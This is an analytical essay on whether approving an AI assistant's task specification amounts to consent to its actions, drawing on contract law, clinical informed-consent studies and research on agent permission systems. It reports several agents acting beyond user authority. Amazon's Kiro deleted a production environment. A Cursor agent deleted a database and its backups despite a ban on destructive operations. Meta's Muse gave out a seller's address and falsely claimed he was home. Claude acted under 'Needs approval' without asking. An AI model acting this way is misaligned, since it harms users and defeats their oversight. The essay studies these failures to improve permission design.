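Contract law comes closer to P3. Under the objective theory of contract, people are bound by what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, whatever they privately meant. This is the basis of the "duty to read", under which a signature generally binds the signer even to terms they haven't read. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette vending machine without reading the small print, which excluded any warranty not stated in the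 agreement. The machine soon stopped working, and the court held that the exclusion bound her.

This rule protects the other party, who can rely on a signature without finding out what the signer understood. It disadvantages people who sign long forms they had little chance of understanding or changing, and it gives drafters little reason to write clearly. However, approving a vague text may not count as agreeing to much. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, discussing purchases by autonomous software, quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough objective intent to support a contractual promise.

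Insurance law has gone furthest in protecting people from terms they accepted. The reason, according to Fett's *The Reasonable Expectations Doctrine* (1992), is that negotiating each policy separately would cost too much, so customers have to take the standard form or go without insurance. In 1970 the law professor Robert Keeton wrote that courts would honour a customer's objectively reasonable expectations even where careful study of the policy would have ruled them out. The classic application is *Atwater Creamery Co. v. Western National Mutual Insurance Co.* (Open Casebook), in which a burglary policy required visible marks of a break-in and the court set that wording aside in favour of what the insured could reasonably expect.

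The casebook distinguishes this strong form of the doctrine from a weak form, in which expectations only help a court to interpret an ambiguous term. Few US states dispute the weak form, but Texas does not recognise the strong form, and the Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance rejects it. Courts can also favour policyholders by reading ambiguities against whoever drafted the text, and according to *Judge-Made Law and Judge-Made Insurance* they often seem to look for one. *The Expectations Principle as a Regulative Ideal* traces the disagreement among states to a conflict between insurers, who need to predict what they will owe, and customers, who know much less about what they have bought.

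The worker would need the strong form. "No two files are identical" is clearly true of an empty folder, so a doctrine about ambiguity would not help her, just as clarifying the word "vehicle" would not have settled the case of the truck in the park. She has a fair claim to similar protection because the assistant drafted the text, as an insurer drafts a policy. But she could have edited it, which insurance customers usually can't do. Strong protection might also lead designers to send users longer texts and more questions, because they couldn't predict which results they would have to answer for, and people already read only part of what they approve.

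### Answerable for it, or in favour of it

The rules of agency and contract show that P3 combines two claims:

P3a. Whoever approves S is answerable for whatever S permits.

P3b. Whoever approves S wants whatever S permits.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act that the agent had no authority to perform. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that this depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a worker tells her accountant that her human assistant handles everything to do with the receipts, but privately tells the assistant never to agree to extra fees. If the assistant agrees to a rush fee anyway, the accountant can probably hold the worker to it, and the worker can complain to the assistant, who had a duty to stay within actual authority. The worker might instead be glad of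 an unauthorized act, for example if the assistant sends the receipts to a stand-in accountant without permission.

Recent rules for automated contracts address answerability in a similar way. The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) offers its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) to countries for adoption. The United Nations explains that automation can create a "disconnect" between people and their contractual actions, especially when it is hard to trace a system's output to anyone's will. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny this. So if the worker's assistant orders a paid courier, she may have to answer for the order even though she never imagined it. Article 7 attributes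 the order to her without implying that she wanted it, and it leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules.

P3b is false, because the worker can understand and approve clauses (a) and (b) without wanting an empty folder. P3a is true in some settings, chiefly where an outsider has relied on the approval, but it is too broad as a general rule. Agency law makes principals answerable for acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority, and a text can permit many acts outside both.

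The designer's defence is plausible because of P3a, but its conclusion depends on P3b. Even P3a gives the designer little help with the folder, because although outsiders such as the courier and the accountant may need to rely on the worker's approval, no outsider relied on the deletion of her receipts. The dispute is between her and the company that made the assistant, and the specification is not a contract between them. If the company wants her to bear such losses, it has to rely on its own terms of service, and she may have a good objection to those too. The specification is at most evidence of what she wanted, and an assistant that has read it, knows how offices work and can ask her a question has better evidence than the specification alone.

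## What people understand when they give informed consent

The clauses are good evidence of what the worker wanted only if she understood them, and premise P1 of the designer's defence assumes she did. Medicine has the longest record of testing this assumption. People who join a clinical trial sign a form that someone else wrote about future events, and for decades researchers have asked them afterwards what they thought they were agreeing to.

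Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, list five elements of informed consent. Researchers must disclose the relevant facts. The participant must understand them, have the mental capacity to decide, be free from coercion, and make a decision. Courts have mostly dealt with disclosure, because a judge can establish what a doctor told a patient more easily than what the patient understood.

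### What a doctor has to mention

Most American courts once required doctors to warn patients only of the risks that other local doctors usually mentioned. In 1972 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this rule in *Canterbury v Spence*, a case about a man who developed paralysis after back surgery and a fall in hospital. The court doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and feared that their silence would be mistaken for one. It held that a risk is material, and the doctor should disclose it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to give it weight in deciding whether to have the treatment. It did not require doctors to discuss every remote risk, or to guess what each patient would privately consider important.

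*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) took British law further on that last point. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor's policy was not to mention this risk, because most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with serious disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to care about it. The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely collecting signatures.

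Both halves of the British test apply to the receipts. Any reasonable worker would want to know that the assistant can open payslips, so the assistant has to mention it. Only this worker cares about the extra copy of her signed form, so the assistant has to mention that only if something in her files or past instructions should have alerted it to her concern. The American court also held that doctors must volunteer information, because few patients would know what to ask without an explanation. Likewise, the worker would not know to ask about the payslips unless the assistant explained.

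The court in *Canterbury v Spence* was also wary of asking injured patients whether they would have refused treatment if they had known the risk. It thought their answers would be little more than guesses, coloured by the injury, so it asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. An approver's verdict on an action is unreliable for the same reason if she gives it only after the files are gone. But a prudent person has no special reason to keep two copies of a form, so the court's test would protect the worker least where her wishes are unusual.

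Neither case helps the designer with P1. According to a footnote in the American judgment, doctors fulfil their duty by making a reasonable effort to inform the patient, even though the patient "may not fully grasp" the information. Legally adequate disclosure therefore doesn't show that the patient understood.

### What trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to join clinical trials, or whose guardians had agreed for them. They left out studies that tested ways of improving consent, so their figures describe ordinary practice. Many trials use randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Some give one group a placebo, which looks like the treatment but has no active ingredient.

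| What participants should know | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Its risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| The name of at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| What randomisation is | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

The studies varied widely, and each row draws on a different set of them, but an informed decision requires all of this knowledge. If all six figures had come from one group of people, at most 52% of them could have understood everything. Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain or that researchers have not tried hard enough, but they acknowledge that their analysis may not have been able to detect a change.

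A newer review by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), also titled *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, covers 117 studies and 22,118 people. Placebo and randomisation were again the least understood. Its estimate for understanding of placebo is only 4.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the 53.3% in the review it updates, so its ranking is more useful than its percentages.

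Consent forms normally state that a trial uses randomisation or a placebo, but participants have to work out for themselves what this means for them. For example, they might take an inert pill for a year, or their doctor's view of what they need will not affect which pill they get. Difficulty drawing such inferences may not fully explain participants' poor understanding, because they did almost as badly at naming a risk, which takes only memory. People also scored lower on several items when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

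*Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) separated facts from inference more directly. In the study, 175 young patients and caregivers at a Toronto clinic received information about a research registry, then answered twelve true-or-false questions. They got about 90% of the eleven questions about facts in the material right, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the twelfth, which was whether they themselves were eligible to join.

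Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers, so something must have led people to the wrong one. The registry was for people with one form of childhood arthritis, and most participants did not qualify for it. They may have assumed that a researcher would only give them a consent form for a study they could join. In the same way, a worker could assume that an assistant would only request access to /finance if it needed everything in it. This result comes from one question in one clinic, but it shows that people can know nearly every stated fact and still misjudge how those facts apply to them.

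### Right sentences, wrong picture

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients in research studies who had not appreciated the difference between research and treatment. They called this the therapeutic misconception, as Henderson, Churchill and colleagues recount in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (2007). A doctor treating a patient chooses a drug and adjusts the dose to suit that patient. In a trial, a written protocol limits such choices so that researchers can compare groups and learn how to help future patients. Participants with the misconception believe that their treatment will be tailored to them, or have unreasonable expectations of benefit.

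A patient can read a consent form correctly and still misunderstand what they are agreeing to. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* quotes a cancer patient who knew that a computer would choose the treatment group at random, but said that staff would enter details of a patient's condition and the computer would then "say this will be more appropriate". The patient expected a high symptom score to lead to the group for more severe cases.

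This patient could have passed a test on the sentence about random selection. The mistake arose because the patient believed that hospitals choose treatments to suit patients, and interpreted "random" to fit that belief. Jackson noticed the same habit in readers of software documents. An approver may similarly understand every clause of the specification but assume that the assistant will behave like a considerate colleague, who would close a payslip after opening it by mistake. Explaining the clauses again would not correct that assumption.

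Other people understand what a trial is but misjudge the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a new drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. Horng and Grady named this error "therapeutic misestimation". They think its seriousness depends on the size of the mistake and the person's circumstances, whereas therapeutic misconception is always an ethical problem. Better figures would help the violinist but not someone who thinks the computer is choosing the best treatment.

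Researchers may overcount misconceptions, because a participant who says "this will help me" may only be expressing hope. *Paediatric biobanking for health* notes that hope and misconception are hard to tell apart when parents enrol a seriously ill child. But hope cannot explain the cancer patient's account of the computer, which was a claim about how the trial worked.

Misunderstandings about a trial can be corrected, at least partly. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, 154 people considered joining hypothetical trials, and about half of them received "scientific reframing", an explanation of the reasons for a trial's methods. This group's average misconception score was 24.9, compared with 30.9 in the control group. About 52% were willing to join, compared with 56% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate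 effect on willingness, but it gives designers little reason to fear that a franker explanation would drive users away.

### What improves understanding

In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve consent. Longer conversations with staff had the best record, with significant gains in three of five trials, while videos and other multimedia helped in only three of twelve. Quizzes with feedback raised scores every time, but people may have memorised the answers. Tam and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis which also found that longer discussions and better forms helped more than multimedia. In Chan's experiment, people strongly preferred the video to the written form but understood it no better.

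In a teach-back conversation, the participant explains the study in their own words and the researcher corrects any mistakes. This can reveal misunderstandings that a nod or a signature would hide. Similar interactive methods have done well in trials of consent to treatment, although many of those trials had a high risk of bias. The participant has to do more than repeat what they were told. The cancer patient could have repeated that the selection was random and sounded well informed, but asking "So who decides which treatment you get?" would have exposed the mistake.

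How well a conversation informs people also depends on who does the explaining. *Supporting recruitment into complex trials*, a study of recruitment to a back-pain trial, found that one recruiter had wrongly suggested that every participant would get the real treatment on the first or second attempt. Of the three participants the researchers interviewed, one did not know they had agreed to be in the trial. Repeating the information may help. In interviews for *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial*, participants in East and Southern Africa explained randomisation and placebos more accurately after several information sessions. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could also have come from experience of the trial.

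US regulators have tried to improve the forms. Since 2019 the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, has required most consent forms to begin with a concise summary of the information most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to join. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft template for such a summary. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a form based on that template could replace the full document. They asked 334 healthy adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention trial and gave each person one of three forms.

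| | Original form | Edited form | Summary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
| Average score on 14 questions | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The 14-page version did best overall. Emanuel and colleagues had removed repetition, simplified the wording, put the risks in tables and added timelines, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. But the three-page form also used simple words and tables, and it did no better overall than the original. Editing a text for clarity therefore seems to help more than cutting it to a summary. Emanuel and colleagues also report that when a summary is placed in front of the full form, participants routinely skip the rest.

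The last row of the table gives reason to doubt an approver's own sense of having understood. People given the original form could not answer a third of the questions, yet 93% of them felt well informed. *Closing the loop* describes an even larger gap among people who had read a summary of their own trial's results. Of 145 respondents, 97% said the summary was easy to understand, but only 38% picked the correct interpretation.

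The language of a consent form also affects how well people understand it. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* reports a simulated consent exercise for cancer treatment in which people with limited English received either an English form or a bilingual one. With the bilingual form, 60% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 35% with the English form. This is a large gain, but two in five people given the bilingual form still did not understand the most important fact on it.

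Language models can now rewrite consent forms in seconds. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, an October 2026 review, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms at 15 medical centres from grade 13.9 to 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, however, reviewers thought a model's edits made the descriptions of risk worse. None of the studies in the review showed that patients understood more.

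Evidence from outside surgery is a little more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of people reported understanding a cancer trial better after reading GPT-4's summary. This result is self-reported, with the weaknesses just described, and the model made errors when it went beyond the original form. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) covers a study in which simplified scan reports helped patients understand their results, but the model introduced clinically relevant errors. Patients who read only the simplified version have no way to spot such errors. A direct test of simplified consent forms is under way at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to PlainTrial, it is designed to compare original and AI-simplified forms, as text and as podcasts,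 with 230 people.

### Consent to studies nobody has planned

People who give blood or tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for research, often can't know what researchers will use it for, because nobody has designed the studies yet. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, which covers a range of future research. Broad consent is the nearest medical equivalent to a standing rule, such as permission for an assistant to email receipts to the accountant whenever it needs to.

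The Common Rule allows broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable samples and data, but sets conditions that standing rules for software rarely meet. The form must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect the studies that follow. If participants will not be told about individual studies, the form must include that fact and a warning that they might have refused some of them. A standing rule for an assistant could include a similar warning that users may not be told about individual actions and might have refused some of them.

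Supporters of broad consent argue that contacting thousands of donors before each study would be slow and expensive, and would annoy many who are happy to help with anything. Critics reply that nobody can be informed about a study that doesn't exist yet. Supporters can answer that donors are agreeing to a system of oversight, in which an ethics committee considers new uses and donors can withdraw. On that view, the case for broad consent depends on the quality of the oversight, and it would be much weaker for a standing rule whose later uses nobody checks.

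From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University. Many believed it was for research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe, but the consent form referred to "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, and the ancestry findings conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the remaining samples. The wording of the form arguably covered the schizophrenia research, but many donors had not meant to allow it.

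Researchers are starting to use software to determine what past consent covers. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify what trial consent forms allow researchers to do with the data later. Such a system can find what a form permits but not what the participant thought it meant, and the participant may no longer be available to ask when the data is reused.

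### From the clinic to the office

Task approval resembles trial consent in the ways that matter most for P1: the party that wants to go ahead usually drafts the text, and the person who agrees to it knows less about what will follow. Both the consent studies and the experiments on formal specifications also found that people's confidence is a poor indicator of their understanding.

Medical consent has better protection, though. Joining a trial is usually one major decision, and a professional can answer questions and may notice confusion. A worker may approve dozens of small requests a day, alone, and become less attentive with each one. An ethics board also reviews the trial before any patient sees the form, and can reject it if the risks are unreasonable. A patient who misunderstands randomisation therefore still joins a study that outsiders have judged acceptable, whereas nobody but the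 approver has checked clauses (a) and (b). *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* argues that emergency research may be ethical even if participants don't understand it. Even if that is right in a hospital, the argument would be hard to extend to an office where the approver is the only safeguard.

Other differences favour the worker. She isn't ill or frightened, and Tam and colleagues found that critically ill patients were less likely to understand a study's nature and benefits. She also knows her own files better than most patients know medicine, and she can reverse some mistakes. The trial figures therefore don't apply to her directly, since she may understand more or less than the trial participants did.

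A consent form can list a trial's blood tests and clinic visits because the protocol is written first. But the receipts clauses describe only a result. Even a form as clear as Emanuel's 14-page version could not have warned the worker about the payslips unless somebody had first worked out that the assistant would have access to them.

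## How permissions are derived from an approved task

The worker's assistant derived its permissions after she had approved clauses (a) and (b), and those permissions were broader than the clauses. Somebody or something chose the wider access, and who or what did so varies between systems. Premise P2 of the designer's defence, that S permits the action, leaves out this choice, as if the permissions only restated the clauses.

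### Where the permission comes from

Michael and Roesner compared 21 systems, proposed from 2024 to 2026, that let each user set limits for their own agent. They recorded how each system turns the user's input into the policy it enforces.

| Derivation | In the receipts example | What the worker can see | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | She sets the rule "read /finance/travel", and the software enforces that rule. | The rule itself | 9 |
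| Deterministic | She ticks "travel receipts", and a fixed procedure converts this into folders. | Her choice, which always gives the same result | 2 |
| AI-compiled | She writes "don't open anything private", and a language model turns this into a list of folders. | Her own sentence, and the list if the system shows it | 4 |
| AI-predicted | She asks for the receipts to be sent, and a language model infers that this requires /finance. | Her request, and the inferred permission if the system shows it | 7 |

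One proposal offers three of these methods, and another keeps no internal policy at all, so the column does not add up to 21.

P2 is easy to check with exact derivation, because the software applies the rule the worker approved. With AI-predicted derivation, "S permits a" means only that a language model judged that someone who made this request would allow a. That judgment may be good, but the model made it, not the worker, and she can't correct it unless she sees it.

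A system can show its prediction to the user. Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user can write that the agent may look at the calendar for July. A language model converts the sentence into a formal permission, which the user can review and edit before it takes effect. The system can also infer what access a task needs and put the result through the same process. In the receipts example, the worker would see the line "read /finance". This would be her first chance to notice that the permission also covers the payslips, if she remembered that they were in that folder.

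Exact rules are safer in this respect, but they require the most work from the user, and some require a formal language of the kind that people misread in the experiments on temporal logic. Twelve of the 21 proposals try to spare users this work. Six accept instructions in ordinary language, five predict the policy without asking for one, and one predicts it from a few of the user's past decisions. Michael and Roesner found no proposal that combined little effort for the user with a formally defined policy and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

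### "Needs approval"

The five commercial agents in the survey are closed products, so Michael and Roesner could study only their settings and behaviour. They found that the agents tended either to ask the user about nearly everything or to leave decisions to an automatic reviewer that the user could hardly see or control.

The clearest example is the email draft that Claude created under "Needs approval" without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this in fresh sessions at least three times in June and July 2026, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They concluded that a language model sometimes reviewed the action in the user's place without telling the user. Users had no way to require their own approval for every draft.

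A draft does little harm, and many people would find a prompt for each one tiresome. But users rely on the label when they decide what to connect. A worker who expects to be asked before every action might connect a mailbox she would otherwise keep separate. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also has an automatic reviewer, but it is a separate setting and is off by default. When turned on, it covers every tool in the session.

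### Four parts of a boundary

The permissions in most of these products attach to a tool, meaning a function that the agent can call, such as "search files" or "send email". Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, argue that the name of a tool says little about risk, since the same search can look through a project folder or someone's entire home directory. Their alternative, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its tools and describes every action in four parts:

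- input scope, or where the data comes from
- destination, or where the data goes
- sensitivity, or whether the data is private or derives from something private
- effect, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

A user's approval creates a boundary with the same four parts. The software then checks whether the new action lies within the boundary on each of them. If ⊑ means "lies within" and the primes mark the approved boundary, the rule is:

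action ⊑ boundary if and only if input ⊑ input′ and destination ⊑ destination′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effect ⊑ effect′

Access to a folder includes access to each file in it, and access to the computer's whole file system includes access to the folder. Permission to read and write includes permission to read. If any part of an action falls outside the approved permissions, the user must make a new decision.

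Suppose the worker has marked the payslips as sensitive and approved sending receipts to the accountant. The assistant then tries to send two attachments:

| | Approved boundary | August hotel bill to the accountant | Payslip to the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input scope | Files in /finance/travel | Within | Outside |
| Destination | The accountant's address | Within | Within |
| Sensitivity | Ordinary data only | Within | Outside |
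| Effect | Write, which includes sending | Within | Within |
| Result | | The email goes out | The software asks her |

Permission to use the email tool would have allowed both messages. The user can also state absolute bans, such as "never email payslips", which no later approval overrides. When several approvals and refusals cover an action, the narrowest ones apply, and if those disagree, the software asks the user.

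A boundary protects the payslips much better than it protects the originals. To carry out clause (b), the assistant needs permission to delete in /finance/travel. Deleting a spare copy of a hotel bill and deleting the last copy involve the same folder, the same kind of data and the same effect, so a boundary that allows the first also allows the second. The worker could approve deletions one file at a time, but then she would have to check which files were spare, which is the job she wanted to hand over. Tidying the folder differs from emptying it in what remains afterwards, and none of the four parts describes that.

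### What the ConLeash tests measured

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 984 action sequences for 13 sets of tools, including email, file storage and the chat service Slack. A language model generated the sequences and the researchers reviewed them. Most began with ordinary actions that established a boundary and later included one that crossed it or broke a ban. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 actions. It let through 98.3% of the harmless ones without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped.

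Mistakes accumulate over a longer task. ConLeash got every action right in 96.1% of sequences that used tools from one set, but in 82.6% of sequences that combined several sets. Some errors were unnecessary prompts, which take up the user's time but do not expose data.

The researchers produced the benchmark's correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore tests how reliably the software applies its definition of a boundary, not whether that definition matches what users would want. The weak point is the language model that assigns the four labels, because ordinary software then compares them and always gives the same result for the same labels. If the model labels a payslip as ordinary data, a correct comparison can still let it through. Labelling also accounts for nearly all the delay, taking 4.69 seconds per action compared with 8.2 milliseconds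 for the check.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. They judged that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them. A standing "Always Allow" for each tool detected none, since it stops checking after the first approval. The automatic reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code detected six. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and the reviewer approved the deletion as a local file operation.

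Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Claude Code is lopsided. Claude Code's reviewer looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while ConLeash looks for actions that go beyond the user's earlier consent, and the researchers counted only these crossings. The result still shows that a reviewer can work as designed and miss almost every departure from what the user agreed to. ConLeash missed 13 crossings, about one for every four sessions.

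In one study, 16 participants each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. A lasting permission in ConLeash applied only within a boundary, and the software asked again when the agent crossed it. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and participants felt much more confident that they knew what they had permitted.

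That confidence is weaker evidence than the choices, because people in other experiments often felt sure and were wrong. One of the researchers also watched every session by video, which may have encouraged favorable ratings. In three further tasks, participants wrote bans in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The three failures came from wording too vague for it, such as "don't touch my photos". A person would understand that sentence immediately, but might still need to ask whether it bans viewing the photos.

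### More access than the errand needs

Access most often exceeds what a task needs because permissions are attached to tools. Some products let users restrict an "Always Allow" permission to one project directory. Li and colleagues point out that this restriction controls when the agent may use the tool without asking, but doesn't limit what the tool can reach. An agent working in /finance/travel could search the whole computer under such a rule. If one tool can both list and delete files, the same permission may also cover both actions.

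Access can also come from the user's account. When the worker connects her assistant to the firm's file server, it usually logs in as her, and the server gives it all the access she has accumulated over the years. Similarly, someone who lets an agent review one public issue on GitHub may give it access to every private repository in the account. Michael and Roesner saw a version of this in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its ordinary chat mode required approval for each action covered by a permission, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

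Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, used borrowed authority to delete a production environment, the live version of a system, in an incident that became public in 2026. Li and colleagues attribute this to permission boundaries that were not rigorous enough. Amazon denied that the AI was to blame and called the incident user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

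Amazon's account supports the point about borrowed authority more than it rebuts it. If the engineer's role allowed the deletion, then P2 is true in the narrow sense that the system's settings permitted the deletion. But nobody had derived that permission from the task. The role already included it, and the agent acquired the role. An engineer may hold such a permission for years and never use it, because colleagues know which powers are for emergencies. The access settings don't record that understanding. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, which is a good reason to narrow the role whether a person or an agent is using it.

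Written instructions are a poor substitute for narrower access. Li and colleagues mention another coding agent, running on a Claude model in the programming tool Cursor, that deleted a company's production database and all its backups with a single command, even though the agent's instructions explicitly prohibited destructive operations.

Permissions that are each reasonable can together allow more than the task requires. Suppose the worker lets the assistant read anything in /finance and email the accountant. The assistant opens her payslip to find her staff number, copies the page into a summary of her travel costs, and emails the summary to the accountant. It had permission for each step, but it has now sent her salary outside the office, which she never approved.

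ConLeash deals with such chains by tracking sensitive data. A file made from a payslip inherits the payslip's label, even if the agent compresses or renames it. When an agent runs a program whose workings the software can't inspect, the software labels the output as sensitive to be safe. A ban on sending sensitive data outside the firm would then stop the summary. However, a harmless list of train fares may also be labelled sensitive just because a program sorted it.

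### Everything the assistant can do

An assistant's effective permission is everything it can do under all its grants, roles and rules combined, which can be much more than the worker most recently allowed. Suppose she let the assistant read all of /finance for a tax return in spring, and now gives it access to /finance/travel. Withdrawing the new permission changes nothing, because the old one still covers the folder. *AC4A* describes this problem with overlapping calendar permissions and leaves users to manage the overlaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had a similar weakness when Michael and Roesner tested it. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them, and the app offered no way to revoke them.

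Some permissions let their holder create others, so adding up the grants is still not enough. An assistant that can edit a folder's sharing settings can give the accountant access, and the accountant's own software may then pass the files on. In 1976 the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether anyone could always work out in advance where such a chain might lead.

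The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command first checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. For example, one command might let the owner of a folder give anyone else the right to read it.

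A right can leak if some sequence of commands, starting from a given table, would put it in a cell that did not contain it before. To avoid counting legitimate sharing as a leak, the analyst first removes the users who are trusted to pass the right on. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary protection systems, whether a right can leak. For any computation, they showed how to build a table and commands that imitate it, so that the right leaks exactly when the computation finishes. A general test for leaks could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

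Some restricted systems escape the result:

- If each command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm can decide whether a right leaks. This is in the 1976 paper too.
- If no command can create new users, programs or objects, the table has only finitely many possible states. A computer could in principle check them all, though this may take impractically long.
- In the "take-grant" model, rights spread only through a few fixed rules. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that the time needed to answer the question there grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

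Forbidding commands to remove rights doesn't help by itself, as Harrison and Ruzzo later proved.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but someone might still be able to prove that a particular assistant can't reach the payslips. A designer can make such a proof easier by choosing one of the restricted forms. ConLeash avoids the problem by checking only whether the next action lies within an approved boundary, which it can always decide. It doesn't predict what rights might exist ten steps later. A worker may want to know, before approving, what the assistant could ever do. If the assistant can open accounts, create access keys and start other agents, the designer may have no general way to answer that.

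### From one yes to a rule

Asking about every action would wear users out, so many systems turn a single answer into a standing rule. ConLeash offers the user broader versions of the requested action to approve. After a request to read one receipt, the worker could allow access to that file, its folder or the folder above. She has the same files in mind in each case, but the last option also gives access to the payslips.

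Natalie Brigham, Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues built Janus, released in July 2026, to compare ways of involving users in permission decisions. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, it includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Simulated users can't show how often real people would accept such a rule, but the same problem would arise with real people, because one action is consistent with many rules and approving it doesn't show which of them the user would accept. Two of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey update their policies from users' answers and give users no way to prevent or reverse the change.

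Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in September 2026, shows how such a rule can go wrong. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse can propose an action, but a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. SiliconANGLE adds that the system first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and notifies the user only if it finds none. This arrangement is sound in principle, because Muse can't override Sentinel and so doesn't decide whether its own proposals are allowed.

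Later that month, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and agreed to a pickup without Robb's knowledge. Within a day of the request, the buyer arrived at Robb's home late at night. Robb was out, but Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. The Guardian reviewed the messages and reported that the buyer waited for about 20 minutes.

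On 28 September, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. Robb's later account suggests that Muse used permissions it already had. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse the address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. After reviewing the activity with Meta, Robb learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. Sentinel would therefore have found a matching policy and not needed to notify anyone.

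A ConLeash boundary might have caught part of this. If Robb had marked the address as sensitive, the software would have distinguished a reply containing it from one about the keyboard's condition, and would have requested approval. But "Yep, I'm here!" contains no private data, and it goes to the same buyer through the same tool, with the same effect on the computer, as any other reply. It was harmful because it was false and someone outside was acting on it. A human helper might have had implied authority to give a pickup address, but hardly to tell a buyer that an absent seller was at home.

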